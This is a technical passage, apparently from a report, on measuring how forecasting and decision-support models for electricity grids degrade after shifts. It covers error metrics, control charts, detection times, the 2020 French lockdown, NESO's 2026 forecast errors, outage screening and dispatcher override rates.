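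| Daily mean temperature | Training days at or below | Live days at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 °C | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 15 °C | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 20 °C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The full test uses every observed temperature rather than these four, so the largest gap is at least 0.37. The operator compares it with a limit that depends on the two sample sizes. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the limit is approximately

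1.36 × √((90 + 30) / (90 × 30)) = 0.29.

The gap is larger, so the test raises an alarm. The alarm here means only that the live month was warmer than the training period, which happens every spring with a model trained on winter data. An operator whose training data cover several years can avoid this alarm by comparing April with earlier Aprils.

Larger samples can make the test far too sensitive. Quarter-hourly temperatures would give 8,640 training values and 2,880 live ones, lowering the limit to 0.03, which almost any month would exceed. The formula also assumes independent values, but the temperature at 10:15 is nearly the same as at 10:00. Even daily temperatures are correlated, so the limit of 0.29 is somewhat too low as well.

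The test also checks only one input at a time, so it would miss a change in how often conditions occur together. For example, cold days and windless days may each be as common as before but now coincide more often, giving the model a combination that was rare in its training data.

### Why an input alarm is weak evidence of a worse forecast

In the example, the live month had more days between 15 and 20 °C. People use little heating or cooling at those temperatures, so the load may be easier to predict than in winter. The alarm would then coincide with smaller errors.

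Conversely, a model can get worse while its inputs look normal. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) uses the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example. When people stop commuting, the effect of temperature on load should stay about the same, but the weekly pattern changes sharply. A model given only weather and calendar data would receive ordinary values and produce bad forecasts.

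Past load is a more useful input to monitor in such a case. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a French forecasting model that also uses load from the previous day and the previous week, so checking those inputs could have revealed the drop in demand within days. In Portugal, the distribution of load over the year changed from two peaks to one in 2020, according to *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023). A distribution test could detect such a change, but an operator that waited for a full year of data would learn of it far too late.

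Correcting a biased sensor can also worsen a model trained on its readings, as Kok and colleagues warn. Imagine a thermometer that stands in the sun and reads 2 °C too high, and a model that has learned the relation

load = 200 MW − 4 MW × temperature reading.

When the true temperature is 8 °C, the thermometer reads 10 °C and the model correctly forecasts 160 MW. After a technician moves the thermometer into the shade, it correctly reads 8 °C, but the model forecasts 168 MW. That is 8 MW too high, almost three times the model's usual error. A shift of 2 °C could easily be too small for the distribution test to detect in a month of changeable weather. The operator can prevent this error by retraining the model on corrected past readings before it uses the repaired sensor, or by adding 2 °C to the new readings until the model is retrained.

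An input alarm is useful because it comes early and identifies a particular feed, but only the errors can show whether the forecast has become worse.

### Measuring the error

Once the true load is known, with an estimate of any power that the operator curtailed, the most common indicator is the mean absolute error (MAE). With y as the actual load, f as the forecast and n as the number of forecasts,

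MAE = Σ |y − f| / n.

If the forecasts for four quarter-hours are 100, 110, 120 and 105 MW and the actual loads are 102, 107, 121 and 109 MW, the absolute errors are 2, 3, 1 and 4 MW. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 10 / 4 = 2.5 MW.

An error of 2.5 MW is more significant at a small substation than at a large one. To compare locations, Kok and colleagues divide the MAE by the range of loads observed at each. If the load at a substation varies between 60 and 110 MW, an MAE of 2.5 MW gives a normalised MAE of 2.5 / 50 = 5 per cent. The range should come from the baseline period and stay fixed. Otherwise, a single false reading of 160 MW would double the range and halve the normalised error, even though the forecasts were no better.

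Many forecasters divide each error by the actual load and report the average percentage. This works for a country, whose demand never approaches zero, but fails at a substation with a lot of solar power, where net load can fall close to zero. If the net load at noon is 0.1 MW and the forecast is 1.1 MW, a harmless error of 1 MW is recorded as 1,000 per cent.

The MAE also doesn't show the direction of errors. In the example, forecast minus actual gives −2, +3, −1 and −4 MW, an average of −1 MW, so the forecasts were slightly too low on average. If this signed average stays far from zero for weeks, the model has a bias, which is often easier to correct than scattered errors. Results for individual locations can reveal biases that cancel out in the total. If one substation's forecast is 6 MW too low and another's is 6 MW too high, their combined forecast has no error. *Extending Load Forecasting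 from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* gives the example of a lockdown that raises weekday load in residential areas and lowers it in commercial districts.

#### Forecasts with a range

Some models forecast a range as well as a single value. A 95 per cent interval should contain the actual load 95 per cent of the time, and coverage is the share of loads that fall inside their intervals. If 84 of the day's 96 loads do, coverage is 87.5 per cent. One such day is weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow, since a model that misjudges a single afternoon can miss a dozen loads in a row. If coverage stays near 87 per cent for months, the intervals are too narrow and the dispatcher is keeping less reserve than the stated risk requires.

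Coverage alone rewards vague forecasts. An interval from zero to the substation's maximum load would always contain the actual value and would be useless. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes account of both accuracy and width. It is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the load will be at most x. H(x) is 0 for values below the actual load and 1 from the actual load upwards. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

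For example, suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 100 MW and 110 MW, and the actual load is 104 MW. Between 100 and 104 MW, F is 0.5 and H is 0, which contributes 0.5² × 4 = 1 MW. Between 104 and 110 MW, F is 0.5 and H is 1, which contributes 0.5² × 6 = 1.5 MW. The CRPS is the sum, 2.5 MW. For the same load, a vaguer forecast with equal chances of 90 and 120 MW would score 7.5 MW, and a forecast that gives 110 MW a 100% chance would score 6 MW.

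In live data, the operator sees one actual load per quarter-hour but never the true probability distribution behind it. Kok and colleagues therefore suggest also testing the model on simulated loads, starting with a simple case such as a sine wave plus random noise. The tester knows the true distribution of these loads and can check whether the model predicts it.

#### The OpenSTEF evaluation

Kok and colleagues applied two of these indicators to the OpenSTEF forecasting package. Alliander supplied load measurements from 55 locations of five types: solar parks, wind parks, transformers, substations and medium-voltage feeders. The inputs included weather forecasts, day-ahead prices and typical usage profiles. They used these historical data to compare xgboost, a model that combines many decision trees, with gblinear, a linear model.

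The two models had about the same normalised MAE, but gblinear had the better normalised CRPS. An operator that monitored only the MAE would have considered them equally good and missed that gblinear represented the uncertainty more accurately. Kok and colleagues say that the results are not yet definitive and are meant to illustrate the method, so they are not a basis for choosing between the models. The GridData project plans to publish full test reports by the time it ends in May 2028.

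The choice of indicator also affects which model an operator selects. Kok and colleagues caution against judging a model only on overloads, even though dispatchers care most about them. A model might predict overloads well but ordinary loads badly, which would be a reason to doubt that it has learned how load behaves. Overloads are also rare, so an indicator based on them alone would take much longer to show a change.

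### A cumulative control chart

Daily errors vary too much for a small rise to stand out. In the substation model, a 10 per cent rise moves the average error from 2.8 to 3.08 MW, but ordinary days differ by much more than that. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses until the rise becomes visible.

The operator first decides what rise is worth detecting, here 0.28 MW, and adds half of it to the baseline to get 2.94 MW. Each day, it adds the difference between the day's error and 2.94 to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero, so a long good spell cannot offset a later decline:

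total today = max(0, total yesterday + error today − 2.94).

An alarm follows when the total exceeds a limit, which in this example is 6.5 MW.

| Day | Error (MW) | Error − 2.94 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.16 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.9 | −0.04 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.46 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1.76 | 4.90 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 1.66 | 6.56 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7. A conventional alarm on individual days would have missed the rise, because no single day reached 5.2 MW, three standard deviations above the baseline. The chart's total was last at zero on day 1, so the rise probably began on day 2.

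With a lower limit, the operator detects a rise in error sooner but gets more false alarms. If daily errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 350 days for a limit of 6.5 MW. At that limit, the operator would take 37 days on average to detect a 10 per cent rise and about six days to detect a 50 per cent rise. With a limit of 4 MW, the operator would detect the 10 per cent rise in about 21 days but would have a false alarm roughly every three months.

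### How long detection takes

An operator may prefer to compare the average error over a fixed period with the baseline. Usually it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance, or "power", of detecting a real rise. The number of days needed is

((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.8 / 0.28)² ≈ 50.

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. The other two numbers are the standard deviation and the rise. So the model could be 10 per cent worse for seven weeks before the operator had good evidence of it, and even then the test would have a one-in-five chance of missing the rise.

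| Rise in average error | Independent days needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 202 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 2 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as long. A monthly report can therefore reveal a serious failure but is nearly useless for detecting a decline of a few per cent. The formula also treats the baseline of 2.8 MW as exact. If that figure comes from a year of test days, the operator needs about 59 live days rather than 50. If it comes from only 50 test days, no number of live days will reach 80 per cent power.

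In practice, errors on consecutive days are correlated. A week of broken cloud produces several similar errors in a row, so the second cloudy day adds less information than the first. A common rule multiplies the number of days needed by (1 + r) / (1 − r), where r is the correlation between one day's error and the next day's. With r at 0.5, the factor is 3 and the 50 days become about 150. The 96 errors within a day are even more correlated, which is why the calculation uses one average per day. Correlation between days also causes more false alarms on a CUSUM chart. An operator can set a realistic alarm limit by running the chart on past errors from a period when the model worked normally and counting the false alarms.

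The best way to shorten the wait is to reduce the variation unrelated to the model. If the operator subtracts the error expected for that day's weather, the standard deviation might fall from 0.8 to 0.4 MW. Detecting a rise of 0.28 MW would then take only about 13 independent days. Subtracting a reference method's error on the same day can have a similar effect if the model and the reference method both have larger errors on the same days.

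Adding more indicators looks like another way to detect problems sooner, but each one brings its own false alarms. With 20 independent indicators and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per round of tests is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

An operator that tracked four indicators at each of 55 locations would expect an average of 11 false alarms per round. Dispatchers who receive that many will soon stop reading them. Indicators such as the MAE and the CRPS tend to rise together, so their false alarms would come in clusters, but the average would still be 11.

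The operator could keep the overall false-alarm rate for 20 indicators at or below 5 per cent by making each test stricter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25 per cent. But detecting a 10 per cent rise would then take about 109 days instead of 50. It seems better to choose one or two main indicators before deployment, set alarms on those, and use the rest to look for the cause after an alarm.

### The French lockdown of 2020

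The 2020 lockdown was a sudden shift with a known date. Obst and colleagues at the French electricity company EDF trained load-forecasting models on data from 2012 to August 2019 and tested them on data up to 7 June 2020. Their main model adds up separate effects of temperature, day of the week, time of year and past load. One version stayed fixed, while others kept adjusting the weights of these effects to recent data. One of the adjusting versions also allowed for an abrupt break at the start of the lockdown. The team also tested ARIMA, a simpler method that extrapolates from past load.

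The percentages below are average errors relative to the actual load. The figures in MW are root mean square errors, which give large errors extra weight.

| Model | 1 Sep 2019 – 15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar – 15 Apr | 16 Apr – 7 Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.39%, 1,085 MW | 4.83%, 2,961 MW | 3.12%, 1,753 MW |
| Continually adjusted | 1.26%, 979 MW | 3.66%, 2,351 MW | 1.89%, 1,002 MW |
| Adjusted, with a break | – | 2.73%, 1,902 MW | 1.62%, 854 MW |
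| ARIMA | 4.10%, 3,341 MW | 5.44%, 3,248 MW | 5.59%, 3,135 MW |

The fixed model's percentage error rose to about three and a half times its earlier level, an increase operators would notice without a control chart. Obst and colleagues report that experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. At first, all the models forecast too much load.

*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports that French load returned almost to its earlier level once the government lifted restrictions. This moved conditions back towards those in the training data, so the fixed model's later improvement is no evidence that the model itself recovered. The model's use of recent load may also have contributed to the improvement.

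In the last period, the continually adjusted version's error was only 2 per cent above its pre-lockdown level when measured in MW, but 50 per cent above it when measured as a percentage of load. Whether it had recovered therefore depends on the indicator. During the first month, ARIMA's percentage error rose while its error in MW fell. Lower demand probably explains part of the difference between the indicators, because the same error is a larger percentage of a smaller load. An operator should decide in advance which indicator to use to judge recovery.

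Obst and colleagues also tried a correction based on Italy, whose lockdown began a week earlier. On the first two days in France it reduced the root mean square error from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand. From 16 April the corrected model had an error of 6.09 per cent, almost twice that of the uncorrected one, so a quick correction needs monitoring as much as the original model does.

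These results come from historical data, not a live system. The models received observed temperatures rather than forecasts, so live errors would probably have been higher. However, using observed temperatures rules out worse weather forecasts as a cause of the rise in errors.

### Great Britain in 2026

Each month, NESO publishes the average absolute error of its day-ahead forecast of national demand, measured for every half-hour, together with the average for the same month in the previous five years. The figures for February and March come from NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026), and the rest come from its later reports.

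| Month in 2026 | Error (MW) | Five-year average (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 717 | 684 | +5% |
| March | 985 | 793 | +24% |
| April | 754 | 732 | +3% |
| May | 735 | 630 | +17% |
| June | 922 | 546 | +69% |
| July | 813 | 525 | +55% |

The March rise was over by April. NESO attributes most of the error to sunshine forecasts. Small solar installations reduce demand on the national grid, so an error in forecast sunshine causes an error in forecast demand. On three consecutive days at the end of the month, solar output peaked at 10.8, 4.1 and 9.5 GW. The largest demand error, 5.5 GW, came on the second day. NESO notes that the size of the error did not depend simply on the amount of solar power, which suggests that changing cloud was the problem.

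The June rise was larger and had more than one cause. Britain had a heatwave with a provisional June record of 37.7 °C, and NESO reports that its existing tools and AI models performed poorly in the conditions. But the largest error of the month, 4.6 GW, occurred on 8 June, when the weather was still cool and cloudy. NESO names solar forecasting as the main obstacle.

The monthly figures for July do not show what happened after the shift, because they combine the effects of the weather, the solar forecasts and technical faults. The weather remained hot, and NESO's older forecasting tools had numerous faults while NESO moved its IT services to a new platform.

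NESO's wind forecast error in June was 3.6 per cent of capacity, below the five-year average of 4.6 per cent, so its forecasting had not worsened in every area. The wind indicator leaves out sites that NESO had instructed to change their output, which avoids counting its own interventions as forecast errors.

The five-year average is a moving baseline, and months with large errors raise it, which hides part of any steady decline in accuracy. The March average was 793 MW in the 2025–26 report but 813 MW in the following year's table, after the 985 MW error entered the average.

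NESO's figures also don't measure AI performance alone, because NESO is still rebuilding its national demand models with machine learning. In its report covering July, it expected to start using the new models in the third quarter of 2026, after earlier aiming for the second. The existing record could serve as a baseline for them, but almost any replacement would look good if compared only with June and July 2026.

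Outsiders can check the error figures using National Grid ESO's *Day Ahead Half Hourly Demand Forecast Performance*, a public dataset from NESO's predecessor that contains forecasts and actual demand for each half-hour from April 2021. Watt-Logic (2026), an energy blog, calculated an average error of 640 MW since that month and 800 MW in 2026. The second figure agrees with NESO's monthly values, which average 799 MW from January to July. Watt-Logic also points out that NESO updates its demand forecasts during the day but does not publish the updates, so outsiders cannot measure the accuracy of the forecasts dispatchers had when they acted.

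### Systems that recommend actions

NESO, Obst and colleagues, and Kok and colleagues do not report how robust a system that recommends switching actions was in live operation. The published accounts of Swissgrid's Optimizer and TenneT's GridOptions also do not track errors before, during and after a shift.

The closest live indicator in NESO's reports is the "skip rate", which is the volume of cheaper offers the control room passed over for more expensive ones, divided by the volume it should have accepted on price. In July 2026 the rate was 39 per cent (241 of 615 GWh), up from 30 per cent in March. Some skips are unavoidable because of grid limits or because a power station cannot respond in time, and NESO links the recent rise partly to more difficult operating conditions. The rate also combines the decisions of staff and software, so to use a similar indicator for an AI, an operator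 would have to log each recommendation separately from the dispatcher's final action.

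## Measures of harm in safety-critical infrastructure

An average error gives mistakes of the same size equal weight, whatever their effect on the grid. Suppose three models estimate the loading of four lines after an outage. A line is overloaded if its loading is above 100 per cent of its limit.

| Line | True loading | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 60% | 56% |
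| 2 | 70% | 74% | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 80% | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 104% | 108% | 88% | 100% |

C, D and E all have a mean absolute error of 4 percentage points, but only C reports the overload on line 4. Squaring the errors would give D a worse score because it has one large error, but C and E would still tie because their errors differ only in direction. An operator choosing between C and E has to count the missed overloads.

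### Outcomes on the grid

Tjhay and colleagues use reward indicators, which condense the state of the grid into a score, and survival indicators, which record only its collapse. Operators need separate measures to know what kind of harm an AI causes.

| Outcome | What to record | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Time above the limit, in bands of loading | minutes |
| N-1 violation | Number of outages that would cause an overload, highest resulting loading, length of exposure | number, per cent, hours |
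| Energy not supplied | Power cut off from customers × time | MWh |
| Voltage excursion | Depth and time outside the permitted band | per cent, minutes |
| Frequency excursion | Size and duration of the deviation from 50 or 60 Hz | Hz, seconds |
| Unnecessary intervention | Curtailment and switching that the grid turned out not to need | MWh, actions |

Loading bands matter because multiplying an overload's size by its duration can give severe and mild overloads the same score. A line at 120 per cent of its limit for five minutes and a line at 105 per cent for 20 minutes both score 100 percentage-point minutes. But heating grows with the square of the current, so the first line produces heat at 1.44 times the rate it would at its limit, and the second at only 1.10 times.

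An N-1 violation does no damage unless the outage happens. Suppose that for ten hours the loss of one particular line would cut off 200 MW of demand for two hours, or 400 MWh. If that line fails once in five years on average (43,800 hours), the expected loss is

10 / 43,800 × 400 = 0.09 MWh.

The actual loss will almost certainly be zero, so an operator that counts only the energy that customers lost would learn nothing from this exposure or hundreds like it until one ended in a blackout.

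Frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid, so it is weak evidence about one operator's AI. For a tool that buys balancing energy, such as Swissgrid's Optimizer, the imbalance in the operator's own area is more informative.

Without a measure of unnecessary intervention, an AI could score well on every other row of the table by curtailing far too much. In the earlier solar region example, the operator asked for an 8 MW cut when 6 MW would have been enough, so 2 MWh of curtailment every hour was unnecessary in hindsight. Some of that margin is sensible protection against forecast errors, so a rising trend is more worrying than any single value.

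### Missed insecure states and false alarms

A security-assessment model can make two kinds of mistake. It can classify a state as secure although some outage would break a limit, or raise an alarm about a state that is secure. The two rates have different denominators:

miss rate = missed insecure states / all insecure states

false-alarm rate = false alarms / all secure states.

Suppose an operator tests two models on 10,000 hourly states, of which 100 are insecure.

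| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Missed insecure states | 40 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 298 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 3.0% |

F is more accurate but misses 40 per cent of the insecure states. Accuracy is nearly useless here because insecure states are rare. A program that classified every state as secure would be 99 per cent accurate.

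To choose between F and G, the operator has to put a cost on each mistake. Let a false alarm cost €2,000 in unnecessary redispatch. The cost of a miss depends on whether the outage happens while the grid is exposed. If the chance is 1 in 50,000 and the result would be a national blackout costing €5 billion, a miss has an expected cost of €100,000. The totals are

F: 40 × 100,000 + 10 × 2,000 = €4.02 million

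G: 2 × 100,000 + 298 × 2,000 = €0.80 million.

The more accurate model, F, costs five times as much as G, but this ranking depends on what the missed outages would have caused. If each could have blacked out only a town, at a cost of €50 million, a miss has an expected cost of €1,000, so F costs €60,000 and G €598,000. G is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 7.6 times as much as a false alarm (288 extra false alarms divided by 38 fewer misses). A plain count gives a miss that could black out a town the same weight as one that could black out the country, so operators should weight each miss by its likely consequence.

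Another drawback of G is that dispatchers may start to ignore its alarms, because only 98 of the 396 are real. Running a full simulation of each flagged state before alerting the dispatcher would solve this. A false alarm would then use only computing time, and G would be the better model at either cost of a blackout.

Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) designed a neural network that, within stated assumptions, cannot classify an insecure state as secure (*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*). The network is structured so that the states it classifies as secure form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. An optimisation checks whether any part of that region lies outside the truly secure one. If so, the training procedure rescales the model until the region fits inside. The model raises some false alarms because it rejects secure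 states near the edge.

On a simulated 39-bus grid, the false-alarm rate was 2 to 5 per cent and screening was 10 to 20 times faster. The guarantee covers line overloads in the DC approximation, for a chosen list of outages that do not split the grid. It depends on the line limits and grid layout used in the calculation, so an operator would have to repeat the calculation if either changed.

### Power-flow models after a line outage

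Screening for N-1 violations means recalculating the flows for every possible outage. A neural network can do this faster than Newton–Raphson, the standard iterative calculation, but every outage creates a grid that differs from the intact one. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy models trained only on intact grids lose when a line is missing. The models were tested on 2,000 simulated cases with all lines in service and 2,000 with one line missing. The errors below are mean squared errors in the predicted currents.

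| Grid and model | Intact grid | One line out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, PowerFlowNet (large) | 0.051 | 1.467 | 29 times |
| 118-bus, PowerFlowNet (medium) | 0.184 | 4.184 | 23 times |
| 118-bus, ResNet (medium) | 0.594 | 4.536 | 8 times |
| 118-bus, ResNet (small) | 0.113 | 7.897 | 70 times |

Squared error rose by a factor of 8 to 70 across all ten combinations of model and grid. Squaring exaggerates the increase, but the typical error still rose by a factor of about three to eight. That is a serious loss of accuracy for a tool whose main use would be outage screening.

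The small ResNet had the lowest error of the five models on the intact 118-bus grid but the second-highest error after an outage. An operator whose pre-deployment baseline covered only the intact grid would have chosen this model.

Adding outages to the training data reduced the large PowerFlowNet's error after outages from 1.467 to 0.141 when about one training case in a hundred had an outage, and to 0.078 when one in ten did. The paper's text describes this as a test of unseen single outages on the 14-bus grid, but the caption of the results table mentions double outages and both grids, so it is unclear which cases the figures cover.

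Dogoulis and colleagues also conclude that losing a line at a highly connected bus harms accuracy most, but their evidence is mixed. On the 118-bus grid, the error rose by 13 per cent when the lost line was attached to the most connected bus, but by 34 per cent when it was attached to a bus of median connectivity.

*Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation* explains why models fail in this way.

*Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) argues that an outage changes the relation between inputs and outputs. The same loads and generation produce different voltages once a line is missing. A distribution test on the load data would therefore not detect the outage, and the operator would have to track the topology itself.

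Papers disagree on whether it is enough to give the model the new topology as an input. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation* argues that it is not, because the model still has to extrapolate to a grid absent from its training data. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) reports "graceful degradation" on 100 random outages in the 118-bus grid without retraining. That model also has a correction step based on the power-flow equations, which may explain part of the difference.

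Newer models handle outages much better, but they can't be ranked from the published figures because they use different error measures. In *PowerModelsGAT-AI*, Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 13 simulated grids with up to two lines or transformers out of service. They also varied the electrical properties of every line by up to 10 per cent so that the model would not depend on exact values. Its average normalised error for voltage magnitude was 0.89 per cent. When they adapted a base model to another grid by ordinary retraining, errors on earlier grids rose by more than 1,000 per cent. Mixing in old cases and limiting how much important parameters could change kept the rise below 2 per cent.

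Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) trained the neural network in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* only on the intact 118-bus grid, like the models that failed in 2024. Their method represents an outage as extra power entering or leaving at the two ends of the missing line. It starts from a guess at the voltages, calculates the extra power, uses the network to estimate new voltages, and repeats the last two steps until the voltages stop changing. The voltages settled within 50 rounds for all the outages shown.

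The error stayed close to its intact-grid level for many of those outages but was clearly worse for some. An estimate that has converged has stopped changing, but it can still be wrong. The method was also only modestly faster. It took 0.22 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, against 0.49 for Newton–Raphson on an ordinary processor, so the hardware may explain part of the gain.

A model's largest errors can occur in the most dangerous outages. In *Meta-model Neural Process for Probabilistic Power Flow under Varying N-1 System Topologies* (2025), the largest error occurred in the most severe outage, which pushed the voltage below its permitted limit. The error was 3.9 per cent in one test case and 0.47 per cent in another, and the paper presents both as good results. But if the permitted band is 5 per cent either side of the nominal voltage, a 3.9 per cent overestimate would turn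 a true voltage of 92 per cent of nominal into an estimate of 95.6 per cent, which is within the band.

### Average or worst case

Suppose a model has an error of 1 per cent for 176 outages and 40 per cent for one. The average error is 1.2 per cent, and a dispatcher who relied on that average would trust the model for the one outage where it fails. The main argument for worst-case measurement is that a single missed overload can start a cascade, and accurate estimates for other outages do not make up for it.

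The average suits costs that add up over a year, such as unnecessary curtailment, and a larger test set makes it more precise. The maximum error tends to rise with the number of cases, so an operator that doubles its test set will probably record a worse maximum even if the model has not changed. A single corrupt record can also determine the maximum.

*PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) reports both the average and the maximum power mismatch, which measures how far a model's output departs from the rule that the power entering a bus must equal the power leaving it. The benchmark contains 859,800 solved cases on simulated grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, with up to two components out of service. The researchers deliberately included cases where any further rise in load would leave the equations without a solution. Random sampling would rarely produce such cases, so the maximum from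 an ordinary test set may be a poor guide to the errors in them. But because the benchmark has so many stressed cases, its average does not estimate the average in daily operation.

An operator can combine the two approaches because there is a finite number of single outages but an infinite number of possible operating states. For each archived state, it can test every outage and keep the worst error. It can then report the average and the 99th percentile of these worst errors across all the archived states. The 99th percentile is less sensitive to one bad record than the maximum is.

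### What a test without misses can prove

A test on 200 insecure contingencies in which the model misses none does not show that its miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5 per cent.

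If a test finds no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of insecure cases tested. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore requires about 3,000 insecure cases without a miss. A single miss in 200 insecure cases raises the upper bound to 2.35 per cent.

*Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that MISO, a large grid operator in the United States, screens more than 10,000 contingencies every five minutes. If 100 of them were insecure, a miss rate of 1.5 per cent would mean one or two misses in each round.

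Only insecure cases count towards the 200, because a model can only miss a danger in a case that is insecure. If an operator tests 200 contingencies, only ten are insecure and the model misses none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26 per cent. The cases also need to be independent, because the same outage tested at 200 successive five-minute steps on the same day is closer to one case than to 200.

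An operator can collect insecure cases faster by simulating heavy loads and planned outages. The bound then applies to the simulated mix of cases, and it holds in live operation only if the model is no more likely to miss insecure states there than in the simulations.

### The dispatcher as part of the measured system

The grid responds to what the dispatcher does, so measures of harm describe the AI and the dispatcher together. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations in a quarter are wrong, and dispatchers reject 45 of them. A year later, 100 are wrong and dispatchers reject 95. Five wrong actions reach the grid in each quarter, so the harm may look the same although the AI makes twice as many mistakes. During a storm, with less time to check, dispatchers might reject only 70 of the 100, letting 30 reach the grid.

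The override rate, the share of recommendations that dispatchers reject or change, would have shown the decline, but it is hard to interpret alone. For example, two control rooms might each receive 900 sound recommendations and 100 wrong ones.

| | Control room X | Control room Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 870 | 810 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 | 90 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
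| Wrong recommendations stopped | 70% | 10% |

Dispatchers in Y accept wrong advice as readily as sound advice, which suggests that they are not really checking it. The operator has to judge by replay whether the advice was sound to tell the two rooms apart. It should review a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones, because reviewing only rejections would miss the 90 mistakes that dispatchers accepted.

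Acceptance rates do not suit every tool. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options rather than recommending one to accept or reject, partly to keep dispatchers from relying on it too much or too little. For such a tool, an operator could record how often the dispatcher chooses an action outside the list, and whether replay shows that action to be better.

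The share of decisions made in time is a better indicator than the average decision time, as with forecast deadlines. If dispatchers decide much faster over the years, they may have learned the tool well or stopped reading its explanations. The share of the tool's wrong advice that they reject would help to show which.

Some tools are meant to warn the dispatcher about their own failures. In slides for LF Energy's technical council, the AI4REALNET project lists a function for predicting agent failure among the components of AINETUS. Such a function needs its own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and a record of how many minutes' notice each warning gave.

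*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that no standard protocol existed for testing such assistants and suggested that evaluations cover over-reliance and loss of skills. A training simulator is suitable for testing both. Trainers can insert wrong recommendations at no risk to the grid, and can have dispatchers work without the AI once a year to see whether they still perform as well as before.

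### Comparison with railways and air traffic

The AI4REALNET project has since developed a protocol for all three sectors. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes the protocol's 62 indicators and 12 scenarios as a way to assess reliability, adaptability and efficiency. Separate programs for each sector simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the evaluation also covers human workload, trust and user experience. The tests use Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

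The public summaries do not list the 62 indicators, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared how people make decisions in the three sectors. The criteria for judging an assistant, such as trust and relevance, were similar across sectors, while the impacts of decisions were mostly specific to each one. Railways and air traffic resembled each other most. On that basis, the measures in this section would probably divide as follows.

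| Measure | Power grid | Railways | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Overloads, energy not supplied | Collisions, delays | Loss of safe separation, delays |
| Excessive caution | Unnecessary curtailment or switching | Trains held unnecessarily | Flights held unnecessarily |
| Miss and false-alarm rates | Same formula | Same formula | Same formula |
| Override rate, decision time, workload | Same definition | Same definition | Same definition |

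A shared definition can mean different things in different sectors. Airspace capacity depends on how much work controllers can sustain, so a rise in their workload directly limits the number of flights. In a grid control room, the same rise would more likely lead to late decisions or unchecked advice. Sectors also cannot share a time limit, because air-traffic planners may have up to seven days to review a traffic-flow recommendation, while a grid dispatcher may have minutes.

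Railways also have much stricter numerical targets for safety functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) cites limits from fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at the lowest safety level to fewer than one per 100 million hours at the highest. By the rule of three, demonstrating even the lowest level through operation alone would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

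They contrast these limits with the accuracy typically targeted for AI models, which is 80 to 99 per cent. The units differ, but a rough conversion is possible. A model that is 99 per cent accurate and makes a decision every five minutes produces 0.12 errors an hour, which is 12,000 times the limit for the lowest level. It would meet that limit only if fewer than one error in 12,000 were dangerous. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical.

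Separate protection systems can limit the harm from many mistakes by a railway's scheduling AI. If the AI sends two trains towards the same track, the signalling should stop one of them, and the result is a delay. A grid operator can't assume that protection will limit the harm from bad advice in the same way, because disconnecting an overloaded line can start a cascade of failures.

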